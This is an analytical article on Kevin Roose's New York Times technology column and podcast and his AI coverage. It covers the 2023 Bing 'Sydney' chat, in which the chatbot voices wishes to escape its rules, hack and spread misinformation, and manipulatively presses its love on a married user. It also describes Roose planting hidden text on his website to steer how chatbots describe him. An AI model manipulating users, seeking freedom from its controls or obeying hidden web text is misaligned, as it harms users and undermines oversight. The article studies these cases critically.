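# The Shift: Kevin Roose's New York Times column and its coverage of AI

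## The column and the podcast, 2017 to 2026

The Shift was the technology column that Kevin Roose wrote for The New York Times from 2017 until he left the paper in August 2026. It first covered social media, automation and smartphone habits, and by the end its main subject was artificial intelligence. Many readers know it for one installment, from February 2023, about a long conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot told Roose it loved him. Four months before that installment, Roose and the newsletter writer Casey Newton had begun hosting Hard Fork, a weekly Times podcast.

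In *Leaving The Times*, his farewell post of June 2026, Roose recalls first joining the paper in 2011 to cover Wall Street banks for DealBook, its financial news operation, then leaving for New York magazine and a media venture that he declines to name. He returned as a technology columnist in 2017, according to *Tech columnist Roose departing NY Times* (Roush, 2026).

LSTA's *Kevin Roose*, an undated speaker's biography on the events site of a trade association for the American loan market, names the column and gives its subject as the place where tech, business and culture meet. The biography lists Roose's 2021 book *Futureproof* but not Hard Fork, so it probably dates from before the podcast, and it does not show whether the Times kept using the column's name to the end. Firmer evidence of the name's use is a library catalogue entry for a December 2022 column, which has "The Shift" after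 the headline. When Roose announced his departure, both he and the trade press called him simply a tech columnist, so his byline had probably come to matter more than the column's name.

### A column on the news side

American newspapers have traditionally kept news and opinion apart. *Journalists believe news and opinion are separate* (Lerner, 2020) describes the "wall" that publishers relied on for most of the twentieth century to argue that their reporting was fair. In 1970, the Times's editorial page editor, John Oakes, created the op-ed page for the opinions of individuals outside the editorial board.

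A reported column like The Shift is hard to classify as either news or opinion. In the Los Angeles Times' *Analysis on the news pages*, David Lauter, the paper's Washington bureau chief, describes the usual distinction, in which a news story reports what happened, analysis explains why, and commentary judges whether it was good or bad. Most American papers print the first two in the news pages and the third in the opinion section. The Shift combined all three. Roose gathered information as a news reporter would, but he wrote in the first person and gave his own view. An op-ed writer can do that too, but an op-ed can rest on argument alone, while Roose's columns generally drew on some reporting or an experiment.

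The Times nonetheless appears to have run the column as part of its news operation. It filed the Bing piece under technology. When Roose left, the editors he thanked included Pui-Wing Tam, who joined as technology editor in 2015 and became deputy business editor in 2018, according to Editor and Publisher's *Pui-Wing Tam is The New York Times' next Business editor* (2026). The column is perhaps most like a critic's review, in which the writer tries something and then gives a verdict. Lauter allows such reviews as an exception to his own rule.

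Roose had a habit of trying out what he wrote about well before he started the column. His first book, *The Unlikely Disciple*, is a memoir of a college semester he spent undercover at Liberty University, Jerry Falwell's evangelical school. The summaries of his best-known Times pieces on his website include several experiments on himself. He tried to break an addiction to his phone, tried to manipulate chatbots into liking him ("It worked, sort of"), and spent a month with AI companions, which are chatbots that people use as friends or confidants.

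Roose also had access to people inside the industry. A columnist can find out on his own what a product does to its user, but he can learn what a company's managers intend only by getting them to talk.

### Algorithms and automation, 2017 to 2021

The early columns were mostly about large platforms and what their owners had lost control of. In September 2017, when Facebook was under criticism for having let advertisers target antisemitic users, Roose wrote that the company had reached its "Frankenstein moment." According to Newser's *Facebook's 'Screaming, Whiny Humans' Make It Hard to Control* (2017), he was referring to the point in Mary Shelley's novel when the doctor realizes what he has made, and meant that Facebook had built something it could not fully control. Roose returned to the idea of a company surprised by its own software when he wrote about YouTube and, later, chatbots.

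"Here Come the Fake Videos, Too," from March 2018, was about what people now call deepfakes, videos in which software puts one person's face on another person's body. A notice from the USC Institute for Creative Technologies, *Here Come the Fake Videos, Too* (2018), repeats the column's premise and points readers to its expert commentary from the researcher Hao Li. The tools had become relatively easy to use and left few traces of manipulation, and Roose had tried them on himself. Much of the argument rested on this test, because a reader who has seen a newspaper columnist make his own fake can easily believe that people outside research labs can use the technique.

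Roose's January 2019 column drew on his access to the World Economic Forum in Davos, the annual gathering of executives and politicians in Switzerland. He reported that executives talked about automation differently in public than they did with one another. Truthdig's *Executives at Davos Are Eager for Automation* quotes his central claim, that bosses will "never admit it in public" but many want machines to take over their employees' work. It pairs the claim with a 2017 Pew survey in which 72 percent of Americans were very or somewhat worried about automation.

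A columnist at The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) called the Davos piece remarkable and used it to rewrite *The Jetsons*, the cartoon whose hero worked two hours a week in a robot-assisted future. In the updated version, a robot has his job and his old boss has bought a fifth space yacht. The satire goes a little further than the reporting supports. Private talk at a conference is good evidence of what executives want, but executives eager to cut payroll were not the best people to judge whether the machines of 2019 could do the work.

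Roose moved into audio with *Rabbit Hole*, an eight-episode Times podcast he hosted in 2020. It grew out of his reporting on YouTube's recommendation algorithm, which suggests videos based on what the viewer and others have watched. The series followed a young man whom, in Roose's telling, these recommendations had radicalized. It briefly reached first place on the podcast charts and was a finalist for a Peabody Award, an American broadcasting prize. One man's case can show how a slide into extremism might happen step by step, but it cannot separate the software's influence from his own choices or show how many other viewers went the same way.

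The book *Futureproof* (2021) brought together the automation columns and turned them into advice on living and working alongside AI. The New York Times Book Review, which is published by Roose's employer, called it "concise, insightful and sophisticated." The book's main effect on the column came later, when the AI industry became the main story and Roose, by his own account, already had sources there from writing the book.

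### The turn to generative AI

Before 2022, AI in the column mostly meant software that ranked posts and videos or took over routine work. That year it came to mean generative AI, systems that produce text, images or other material on request. The text systems use language models, which engineers train on a very large amount of writing to predict what comes next. The model takes the start of a passage, adds a likely next piece and repeats until it has a paragraph or a page.

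A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation. Older chatbots mostly followed scripts. Newer ones use a language model to generate a likely continuation of the conversation, which serves as the reply.

Roose announced the change of subject in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT was released. *We need to talk about how good A.I. is getting* (Roose, 2022) argued that AI was in a golden age of progress and that it was time to take both its potential and its risks seriously. The excitement then was about image generators, above all OpenAI's DALL-E 2, and language models that few people outside the field had used.

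Dave Karpf replied the same day in *Let's tap the brakes on this AI hype*, complaining that since DALL-E 2 tech journalists had seemed convinced that "The Future" was about to arrive. He had dismissed the metaverse and Web3 (a plan to rebuild the internet on the technology behind cryptocurrencies) as marketing, but he granted that the AI companies were different because their breakthroughs were real and they were passing benchmarks that had seemed out of reach a few years earlier. He and Roose disagreed less about what the systems could do than about how excited a reporter should be about it. Roose was closer to right about the speed of what followed.

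OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and within a week the Times published Roose's *The Brilliance and Weirdness of ChatGPT* (2022). The following month, he explained the excitement about it on WNYC's *What ChatGPT Says About Our Future with AI*. He said that earlier chatbots could handle few types of question and were usually not very good, while ChatGPT could do many kinds of task, often with "a shocking degree of competence." He cited professors who had given it their own exams and found that it passed, in some cases with an A.

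That is secondhand and anecdotal, and professors whose exams it failed had less reason to post. But it illustrates how a columnist with Roose's methods no longer needed a lab's invitation to test the leading product, and how his readers could repeat the test at home the same evening.

### Hard Fork

The column's companion podcast was originally meant to be about cryptocurrency. Roose became interested in audio in 2018, when he guest-hosted an episode of *The Daily*, the Times's flagship news podcast, about a right-wing news outlet on Facebook. He got more praise for it than for anything he had published in print. After *Rabbit Hole*, he studied popular podcasts and decided that the ones he liked were loose conversations between hosts who got on well. He took the idea to Newton, a former reporter at The Verge who writes the tech newsletter Platformer.

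Their first pitch was a three-host show called "Not Gonna Make It," a taunt that crypto enthusiasts aimed at people who had not invested. The Times turned it down. Then Kara Swisher left her own Times podcast, which opened a feed for a technology show, and the two men got the slot. The first name was taken, so they used their second choice, Hard Fork, the term for a change to a blockchain's rules that splits it in two. The show launched in October 2022. Roose recalls that many of its first reviews came from Swisher's listeners, who asked how to get the two of them off her feed.

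In his September farewell, *What was Hard Fork?*, Newton (2026) writes that the crypto boom the show was meant to follow was already over, and one of the first episodes chronicled the collapse of the exchange FTX. ChatGPT came out a few weeks into the run, and using it persuaded both hosts to take language models and the companies building them extremely seriously. Roose gives more practical reasons. He had AI sources and the audience was growing, so they decided to cover AI "pretty much exclusively." Newton says they still made room for other stories, but that the more they talked about AI, the more people listened. The hosts' conviction and the show's commercial interest therefore both favored covering AI from early on, which makes it hard to say how much each explains the turn.

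Over nearly four years and about 200 episodes, Hard Fork regularly interviewed the heads of AI companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic each appeared twice, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind appeared three times. Guests also included teachers, students, doctors and academic researchers. Solid audience figures are scarce. Roose claims only "respectable numbers" in his farewell post, and his website calls the show one of the most popular tech podcasts in the world without giving a figure. Two live shows in San Francisco sold out, and TIME included the podcast in a list of the 100 best of all time.

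The column and the podcast drew on the same reporting but treated it differently. For the column, Roose spent a month with AI companions on his own and concluded that they were "surprisingly good company." On the podcast, he and Newton tried early companion chatbots together, so Newton could disagree with him, and the discussion continued from week to week as news came in. By June 2026, Roose was listing "the perils of chatbot companionship" among the show's regular topics, a much darker description than the one in his column. The Bing conversation ran as a column, but Newton also includes it in the podcast's history, as the event that brought AI safety into mainstream discussion.

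Roose wrote that podcast listeners had far more appetite for complicated stories than print readers, "who were usually skimming and distracted." This view helps explain why he chose to continue the podcast rather than the column.

### Leaving the Times

Roose announced his departure on June 18, 2026. He planned to stay until August and then start a company with Newton, because they wanted to own what they made. A week later, they signed with the talent agency UTA. Roush (2026), in *Roose, Newton sign with talent agency*, quotes Variety as reporting that Roose had been a columnist for nine years. Roose rounds this up to a decade on his website.

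The end of Hard Fork is harder to date than the end of the column. In a June post, Roose said the final episode would come out in August, but on September 17 Newton wrote that it was still about to come out. The show probably ran a few weeks longer than originally planned.

Its successor is Machine Gods, which NPR (2026) announced on September 16 as a twice-weekly, video-first show about AI, with a radio version to follow in early 2027. Flynn and Fischer (2026) report that Roose and Casey Newton each own half of the parent company, while NPR distributes the show and sells the advertising. One weekly episode is for interviews and the other for news and analysis. The show was out by October 22, according to *Casey Newton and Kevin Roose Launch 'Machine Gods' AI Podcast With NPR* (2026). The first episode covered misbehaving AI agents and a "sloppelganger" that was taking sales from Roose's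 book on Amazon. The second featured two safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired.

The book was *The AGI Chronicles*, which came out on October 6. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that can do most or all of the mental work people can do, although companies and researchers define it differently. Roose based his history of the race to build it on more than 150 interviews with insiders at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. On September 29, The Atlantic ran an excerpt about the feud between Altman and Amodei and hired Roose as a contributing writer. *Tech columnist Roose joining The Atlantic* (Roush, 2026) reprints the memo in which the editors praise his years of daily reporting in general terms and single out only one Times column, about the chatbot that tried to break up his marriage.

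## The Sydney conversation and later columns on chatbots and their users

In February 2023, Microsoft gave a small group of testers a new version of its Bing search engine, with a chat feature built on an OpenAI language model. Roose tried it and wrote that it had replaced Google as his favorite search engine. On the evening of February 14, he chatted with it for two hours. *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023) described the exchange two days later. The Times published the full transcript alongside it, typos included, so readers could check his account against the conversation.

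### From the rules to the rake

Roose began by asking the chatbot who it was, and it introduced itself as Bing. It declined to give its internal code name, so he offered one that had already leaked, asking, "is it Sydney?" When he asked about its rules, it said it felt good about them and would not change any. He asked what ability it would like, and it chose seeing images, starting with the Northern Lights. When he asked what stressed it out, it cited only rude users and harmful requests.

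Roose then brought up the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self," the part of the personality that people repress. The chatbot summarized some search results, wrote that it was "just a chat mode" with nothing to hide, and then added a few tentative guesses. Roose suggested what such a self might wish for, including different rules, and asked for an answer "as unfiltered as possible." The chatbot called the exercise an experiment. It began with the condition "If I have a shadow self," then wrote the lines that made the conversation famous, about being tired of the Bing team's control and wanting to be free, powerful and alive.

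Roose praised Sydney's honesty and asked who its shadow self most wanted to be, and it answered that it wanted to be a human. He asked what destructive acts might appeal to it, and its answers included hacking and spreading misinformation. Sydney expressed all of these "desires" in reply to requests to imagine something. Roose includes that hypothetical framing when he quotes the "I want to be alive" passage, but omits it near the top of the column, where he writes that Sydney said it wanted to break its rules and become a human. The Times's headline on the transcript, "I Want to Be Alive," also omits it.

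A safety filter deleted three answers on destructive subjects and replaced them with stock messages. After the second deletion, the chatbot asked to change the topic. Roose asked it, "as a friend," to keep going, and the replies turned hostile. The chatbot called him pushy and manipulative and wrote, "Please just leave me alone." He apologized, the chatbot said it forgave him, and he asked whether they could be friends.

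Roose moved to a lighter topic and asked the chatbot about the people who had built it. It came up with Alice, Bob and Carol, and gave them surnames and funny stories when he asked for more. When he said he could not find them on the companies' websites, it replied that these were aliases, because its makers would not tell it their real names. Roose answered that this was unfair, and that they were probably scared it would become too powerful and betray them.

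### The declaration of love

Roose writes in the column that Sydney declared its love "out of nowhere," but the lines just before the declaration make that hard to accept. At the end of a message about hacking, the chatbot asked whether he believed it, trusted it and liked it. "i trust you and i like you!" Roose typed. It called him one of its favorite friends and offered him a question, a secret or a hug. He picked the secret, "something you've never told anyone." The chatbot sent a message that only built suspense, and he urged it on. It then wrote that it was Sydney, not Bing, and that it was in love with him.

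Roose already knew the name Sydney and had typed it himself in his third message. The declaration of love was new, and neither side had mentioned romance before. "Out of nowhere" accurately describes his surprise, but the earlier conversation had made such a declaration more likely. He had spent about an hour offering friendship and asking for confidences, and a hidden love is one of the most conventional secrets in stories.

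The next part of the conversation supports the column better, because Microsoft's chatbot kept talking about love after Roose plainly asked to end the subject, whatever part he had played in starting it. He was curious at first and asked why it loved him and whether it had an ulterior motive. Then he said that he was uncomfortable and that he was married. He tried asking about movies and programming languages, but each answer returned to love, including the one about programming, which first mentioned Python, C++ and Java. The chatbot told him that he and his spouse did not love each other and had just had a boring Valentine's Day dinner.

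Sydney did comply when Roose asked it to switch back to search mode and help him buy a rake, giving him several sober paragraphs on handles and tines. According to the column, it still would not drop its quest for his love. In the transcript, it writes about love again only after Roose thanks it by the name Sydney, it asks whether he wants to talk about something else, and he answers, "no, but i get the feeling you do."

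### Why the chatbot answered as it did

The chatbot predicted its next words from Microsoft's hidden instructions and the whole conversation so far, including its own messages. An emotional question made an emotional answer more likely, and that answer, once part of the conversation, made the next emotional answer more likely still. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* explains that a language model has no default personality after its first stage of training and learns to mimic the author of whatever text it receives. Companies then train it to keep to one persona. Bing kept to its persona when answering search questions but departed from it in a long personal chat.

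Roine, Refsum and Rettberg (2026), in *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!*, trace this process through the transcript as literary critics. They point out that Roose consistently addressed the chatbot as a person. He asked for the surnames of Alice, Bob and Carol, which are stock names from textbook examples, and when he doubted that the names were real, the chatbot worked his doubt into the story. They call the familiar story templates that a chatbot can fall into "masterplots". In their reading, Roose's remark about frightened creators supplied the plot in which an AI rebels, and his "i trust you and i like you!" switched it to a love story. The love story stopped when he asked about a rake, because he was addressing the chatbot as a tool again. This reading fits the transcript well, including the return of the love story once he went back to chatting with Sydney. They also argue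 that companies' pursuit of user engagement taught chatbots to use such plots, which a transcript alone cannot show.

Jones, Satran and Satyanarayan (2024), in *Toward Cultural Interpretability*, reach a similar conclusion by looking at the unwritten rules of conversation. They compare the deleted answers to a speaker's attempt to take back a mistake. Roose would not let the chatbot take them back, which tends to start an argument among English speakers, so the angry replies fit that pattern. "Can I tell you a secret?" is a standard way to get a listener to agree to a new topic. The confession of love that followed gave Roose the closeness and disclosure he had been asking for. They concede that they can only conjecture without examining the inside of the model.

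They are less persuasive on the chatbot's constant repetition, which they treat as verbal skill and, in the second half, as a feature of lovers' talk. For example, when Roose accused it of "love-bombing," it answered that it was "love-learning." Milička and Bednářová (2026), in *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans*, suspect a technical fault in sampling, the step in which the system picks each next word from the likely candidates. The transcript supports this explanation, because the same chains of near-identical sentences appear in the answer about the Northern Lights, long before anyone mentions love. Milička and Bednářová attribute the persona to a long, strange set of instructions from Microsoft, together with the sampling problem and probably incomplete training. If they are right, Roose's prompting was only part of the cause.

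Ezra Klein, an opinion columnist at the same paper, made the simplest objection, in a passage that Jones and colleagues quote. He wrote that Roose wanted Sydney to get weird, and that because people have written countless stories about weird AI, the system predicted he wanted "basically a 'Black Mirror' episode." This is a convincing account of the shadow-self exchange, but it works less well for the second hour, when Roose wanted to change the subject and could not get Sydney to do so. Next-word prediction can explain that hour too, because the system was continuing a long text that had become very romantic, but the system was no longer giving Roose what he asked for.

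Roose had already made much of Klein's case in the column. He wrote that he had pushed the chatbot out of its comfort zone and that most people would never use it this way. He said Sydney was not sentient, and guessed that it was drawing on science fiction or that his own dark questions had made unhinged answers more likely. He said he worried that such systems would learn to influence people and sometimes persuade them to do harm. Explaining how the chatbot produced its answers does not remove that worry, because a manipulative message can work on its reader even if the program that wrote it has no feelings. But Roose also compared Sydney to a moody teenager "trapped, against its will," and later to an obsessive stalker. Both comparisons suggest a mind with intentions of its own, which is at odds with his caveats.

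### Microsoft's limits, and how much Roose had to do with them

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, spoke to Roose the day after the chat and called it "part of the learning process." He said he did not know why Bing had declared its love and that the company might experiment with shorter conversations. He also said such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab."

Microsoft had reached much the same diagnosis in a review of the first week of testing, published on February 16, the day the column ran. In that post, *The new Bing & Edge* (Comeau, 2023), the company said that in sessions of 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into a tone Microsoft had not intended. It thanked testers for trying the limits and mentioned "a few 2 hour chat sessions." On February 17, in a second post under the same heading, an update on chat,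 Microsoft capped conversations at five turns a session and 50 a day, counting one question and one reply as a turn. It said that only about 1 percent of conversations ran to 50 or more messages.

The cap came a day after Roose's column, but he was one of many people reporting trouble with the chatbot. According to the timeline in Willison's *Notes from Bing Chat*, the reporter Benj Edwards wrote about its misbehavior on February 10 and 14, and Willison did so on February 15. Roose's column mentions that the newsletter writer Ben Thompson had also had an encounter with Sydney. *Bing Unbound* reports that a reporter at The Verge got the chatbot to claim it had controlled its developers' webcams. Engadget's *Microsoft limits Bing conversations to prevent disturbing chatbot responses* describes an exchange in which Bing insisted that a Reddit user was wrong about what year it was and wrote,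 "You have not been a good user." OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023) attributed the limits to "a flurry of incidents" involving researchers and journalists.

On November 23, 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user in India named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum about a rude chatbot called Sydney. Mollman (2023), in *You are irrelevant and doomed*, reports that when Gupta threatened to report the chatbot, it replied that no one would listen. Fortune could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but Microsoft confirmed that it had been testing a chat feature under that name in India since late 2020, using earlier models. If the complaint was genuine, it weakens Scott's defense, because even if no laboratory could have found the problem, a user had reported it to Microsoft nearly three months before Roose's conversation.

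Microsoft therefore knew about the fault and had a remedy in mind before the column appeared. Roose's story ran on the front page of the Times, and it probably affected how quickly and how strictly the company acted. Microsoft raised the numerical limits within days to six turns a session and 60 a day, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*, and by March 8 they stood at 10 and 120, as Neowin (2023) reported. In a change more closely related to what Roose had published, Bing now politely refused to continue the conversation when anyone asked about its feelings or about Sydney.

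### "Too boring"

A year later, Roose called the column "probably the most consequential thing I'll ever write." In *What happened next when a chatbot told me to leave my wife* (February 2024), he wrote that Microsoft had given Bing "a lobotomy" and that other companies had stripped their chatbots of strong personalities. He had also heard that engineers at one company listed not breaking up his marriage as the top priority for an upcoming release.

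Since the Sydney conversation, Roose had tested dozens of chatbots and found them bland and too quick to refuse. He wrote that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini talked "like obsequious dorks." He thought Microsoft had been right to pull Sydney back, and he supported the people working to make AI safer, but he regretted the strength of the backlash. He concluded that if people wanted AI to solve big problems or amaze them, "we might need to unleash it a little."

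Roose's own explanation for the blandness is that the companies made their money from corporate customers, who would not put up with outbursts, and feared regulators, lawsuits and bad press. Most of those pressures would have existed without Sydney, so his explanation leaves less room for his influence than the anecdote about the engineers does.

The verdict also left out a danger of agreeable chatbots. Roine and colleagues compare the Bing transcript with later cases in which a chatbot did harm, or allegedly did, by going along with the user. For three weeks in May 2025, ChatGPT encouraged Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, to believe that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics and that security agencies were probably watching him. Another chatbot, Google's Gemini, helped him out of the delusion. Roose had framed the choice as "lawless AI homewreckers" or "censorious AI drones," which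 left out flattering assistants like the one Brooks used.

### Sydney in the training data

Sydney's notoriety also affected how chatbots responded to Roose's name. For months after the column, readers sent him screenshots of hostile replies. The worst came from a version of Meta's Llama 3, a model with no connection to Bing. When a user asked how it felt about Kevin Roose these days, it produced a long rant that ended, as quoted by Longreads, with "I hate Kevin Roose."

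In The New York Times' *How Do You Change a Chatbot's Mind?* (2024), Roose theorized that AI companies had collected the many stories about Sydney from the web as training data, and that later models had learned to connect his name with the end of a well-known chatbot. "In other words, they saw me as a threat," he wrote.

Bjarnason, in *The LLM honeymoon phase is about to end*, ridiculed the last step. He argued that a language model doesn't take sides and only produces the most plausible response given what people have written. If it says it hates Roose, he reasoned, that must be what people on the internet usually say about him. Bjarnason is right that the training data can explain the hostility without a grudge. But he offers no evidence that most people on the internet dislike Roose, and stories about Sydney's fate could explain the hostility equally well. A model trained on those stories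 may simply answer a question about its feelings as a wronged chatbot would. The two men agree that text about Roose caused the problem but disagree about which text, and Bjarnason's piece doesn't settle the question.

Roose then tried to repair his reputation. On experts' advice, he put invisible text on his website telling AI models to describe him favorably. According to The Decoder's *New York Times writer exposes how AI models can be fooled*, chatbots began praising him within days, though he admitted this could have been a coincidence. As a check, he had added the false claim that he won a Nobel Peace Prize for building orphanages on the moon. ChatGPT found the claim and described it as a joke.

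Roose's experiment was clever, but it could not test his theory about the source of a bias against him in a model's training. A company does not usually retrain a model in a few days, so the chatbots that changed their answers were probably reading his site when they searched the web. The experiment showed that a page's owner could influence answers based on such searches.

Milička and Bednářová provide better evidence that later models absorbed Sydney. They collected 4,536 animal fables from 12 models (their list names only 11), on topics that included relations between humans and AI. Each model wrote as three personas: one with no special instructions, one with Microsoft's original Bing instructions, and one with only the sentence "You are Sydney." Given only that sentence, newer models could play a recognizable Sydney. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, released more than two years after the Bing episode,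 reproduced Sydney's habit of stringing together near-identical phrases. The suspected sampling fault no longer applied, so the model had presumably learned the habit from text.

Milička and Bednářová give that as an example and do not attempt a full analysis of style. They cannot compare the new Sydneys with the original model because it is no longer available. They name Roose's column as one of several routes into the training data, along with Gupta's complaint, blogs and social media.

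### Companions

In 2024, after Sydney's accidental declaration of love, Roose turned to companies that sold that kind of attachment on purpose. For his column on AI companions, published that May, he tested six apps and created 18 characters, according to The New Zealand Herald's reprint. They included a fitness guru named Jared, a therapist named Peter and a trial lawyer named Anna. According to Every's *Kevin Roose Has 18 New Best Friends*, he talked to them every day for a month, told them personal stories and asked their opinion of his outfits.

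Roose covered both critics' fear that artificial friends would replace human ones and defenders' hope that such apps could help people who had nobody else. Johnson (2024), in *Times Tech Writer Hangs With 18 AI Friends for a Month*, reports that things got weird but that Roose came away seeing a way the apps could help. His month was good evidence of what the apps were like to use but much weaker evidence of their effects, because he was a married adult on assignment who knew when the experiment would end. The people most likely to be helped or harmed were lonelier and often younger.

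His column that October was about one of the younger users, Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida. Setzer had killed himself in February 2024 after months of intimate conversation with a Character.AI chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. Roose interviewed the boy's mother, Megan Garcia, who was suing the company. He reported that Setzer had known the chatbot was not a real person but had grown attached to it anyway. He also wrote that claims about the mental health effects of companion apps were largely unproven, and that the apps might make isolation worse for some users. The column was much more cautious than the one in May, which had relied on his own experience.

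A federal judge let most of Garcia's suit go forward in May 2025. That November, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended chats with its characters. In January 2026, the company and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families on undisclosed terms.

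## Reporting on AI companies and the case that powerful AI is near

Roose learned what Sydney and the companion apps were like by using them, but to find out what AI companies expected of their next systems, he needed their executives and employees to talk to him. He reported some of what they told him as ordinary news, in the third person and without giving his opinion. He put the rest in columns, where he said what he thought of it.

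### What the companies' own people feared

On May 30, 2023, Roose published a news article, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023), about a one-sentence statement on the website of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. The statement, which WHYY's *Leading experts warn of a risk of extinction from AI* prints in full, begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 researchers and executives signed it, according to a count that The Daily Beast's *AI Industry Leaders Issue Stark Warning on ‘Risk of Extinction’* attributes to the Times. The signers included Sam Altman and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had left Google that month to speak freely about risk, according to Fortune (2026).

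A sentence that short was easy to sign. It included no probability estimate or specific legal proposal, so the list of signatories showed that many people building AI took the risk of extinction seriously, but not how likely they thought extinction was or what they would give up to prevent it.

That July, Roose wrote about Anthropic for The Shift in "Inside the White-Hot Center of A.I. Doomerism." The company, which former OpenAI employees had founded in 2021, let him spend time with its staff as they prepared to release the chatbot Claude 2. Roose wrote that "dread was a dominant theme" of his conversations with them, and compared himself to a restaurant critic whose hosts will discuss only food poisoning. He came away more reassured than frightened, and wondered how much trouble the world might have avoided if the people who built social media had worried this much about their products.

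It is reasonable to want engineers to worry, but a reporter's visit can show only that they do, not whether their worry changes what a company releases. Anthropic was about to release a new model, and it also had a reason to let a reporter see its anxiety, since a reputation for caution set it apart from OpenAI.

Access was less useful at OpenAI in November. According to *OpenAI's alignment problem* in Platformer, Roose and Casey Newton interviewed Altman for Hard Fork two days before OpenAI's board fired him. They asked about copyright, open-source development and how to avoid the worst outcomes. Newton wrote that he was as stunned as anyone by the firing.

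Altman was back within five days, and most of the old board left. In "A.I. Belongs to the Capitalists Now," his column on the crisis, Roose described a fight between people who saw AI as a profitable new tool and people who saw it as something closer to an alien life form. He concluded that the first group had won. OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled a for-profit company, an unusual structure, and the episode suggested that the board could not use its power against the wishes of investors and staff.

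Roose had good grounds for his account of who won. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) points out that the vast majority of employees threatened to quit if Altman did not return, and that their equity would be worth millions of dollars if the company prospered. Roose's account of what the fight was about has held up less well. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, describes directors who had come to distrust Altman over specific things he had told them or failed to tell them. For example, he had not told them that Microsoft had tested an OpenAI model in India.

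### The "reckless" race and the test in India

In a news report on June 4, 2024, Roose wrote about a group of OpenAI insiders. Eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind had signed an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns about risk. Roose's main source, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked in OpenAI's governance division, said the company was "recklessly racing" to build AGI first.

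Even Newton thought the charges were thin, noting in Platformer that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint was about Bing and that Microsoft denied it. Kokotajlo had told Roose that in 2022 Microsoft began quietly testing a version of Bing in India without the approval of a safety board it ran jointly with OpenAI. He said some OpenAI employees believed this version contained GPT-4, which was then unreleased. Microsoft says the board, called the Deployment Safety Board, had to review models before their first release, and that its processes date from 2021. A Microsoft spokesman, Frank Shaw, told the Times that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4.

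Kokotajlo turned out to be right about the model. Microsoft withdrew its denial soon after the story ran, and Hagey's book also reports the unapproved test as fact. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) summarizes an April 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who found that Microsoft ran the test without clearance and against OpenAI's advice. Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI director, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it.

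The use of GPT-4 in India also changes the account of Sydney's history. In a February 2023 statement, which Semafor also printed, Microsoft said the tests had started with "earlier models" but did not say what they were running by 2022. Deepa Gupta, who complained about a rude chatbot called Sydney in November 2022, may have been talking to an early GPT-4, although no evidence ties her conversation to it.

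The one confirmed breach supports the insiders' complaint that the safety procedures existed but did not slow anything down. It falls well short of supporting the broader claim of a culture of recklessness, because it is a single case and the company that skipped the review was Microsoft.

### The March 2025 essay, premise by premise

By early 2025, Roose had spent more than two years listening to people who expected AGI soon, and on March 14 he wrote that he believed them, in a column titled "Powerful A.I. Is Coming. We're Not Ready." Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2025) places it among several similar columns that spring, including one in which Ezra Klein said that person after person from the labs and the government had been telling him "It's really about to happen."

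Roose opened with a list of beliefs, including that at least one AI company would claim to have created AGI "probably in 2026 or 2027, but possibly as soon as this year" (quoted by Elmer-DeWitt in *Kevin Roose has seen the future of Artificial Intelligence*). He defined AGI as a general-purpose system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. He wrote that people would argue over whether it was "real" AGI, but that the argument would mostly not matter because humans would be losing their monopoly on human-level intelligence either way. He then gave three reasons for taking this seriously.

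His first reason was that the insiders were alarmed. Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis had all said that AGI or something like it was a few years away at most, and Roose found it strange that the people closest to the technology were the most worried about it. The founders of social media companies had not warned that their products might end civilization. He knew that executives had an interest in making their products sound powerful, so he also cited independent experts, including Hinton and the researcher Yoshua Bengio.

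In a Columbia Journalism Review interview about these columns, the tech critic Max Read objected that journalists who repeat the industry's talk of AGI are helping it raise money. He pointed out that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft at the time let OpenAI end the relationship once its board declared that AGI had arrived. These financial incentives are a good reason to discount what Altman says about AGI, but a weaker reason to discount what Hinton or former employees like Kokotajlo say.

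Warnings from within the industry have since grown stronger. Fortune reports that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders, joined a collective warning in July 2026. By September, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), executives and researchers were asking governments and rivals to restrain the whole field. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who had grasped the stakes. Companies looking for investors do not usually ask to be slowed down, although a limit on everyone can also protect whoever is ahead.

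Roose's second reason was that the models kept improving. Early chatbots had made arithmetic mistakes and invented facts. The newer "reasoning" models, which engineers train to work through a problem in steps before answering, did far better on hard mathematics and code. Roose also drew on his own experience, as he had with deepfakes and Bing. He could not program, but he had used AI to build small apps for himself, including one that suggested what to pack in his son's lunch.

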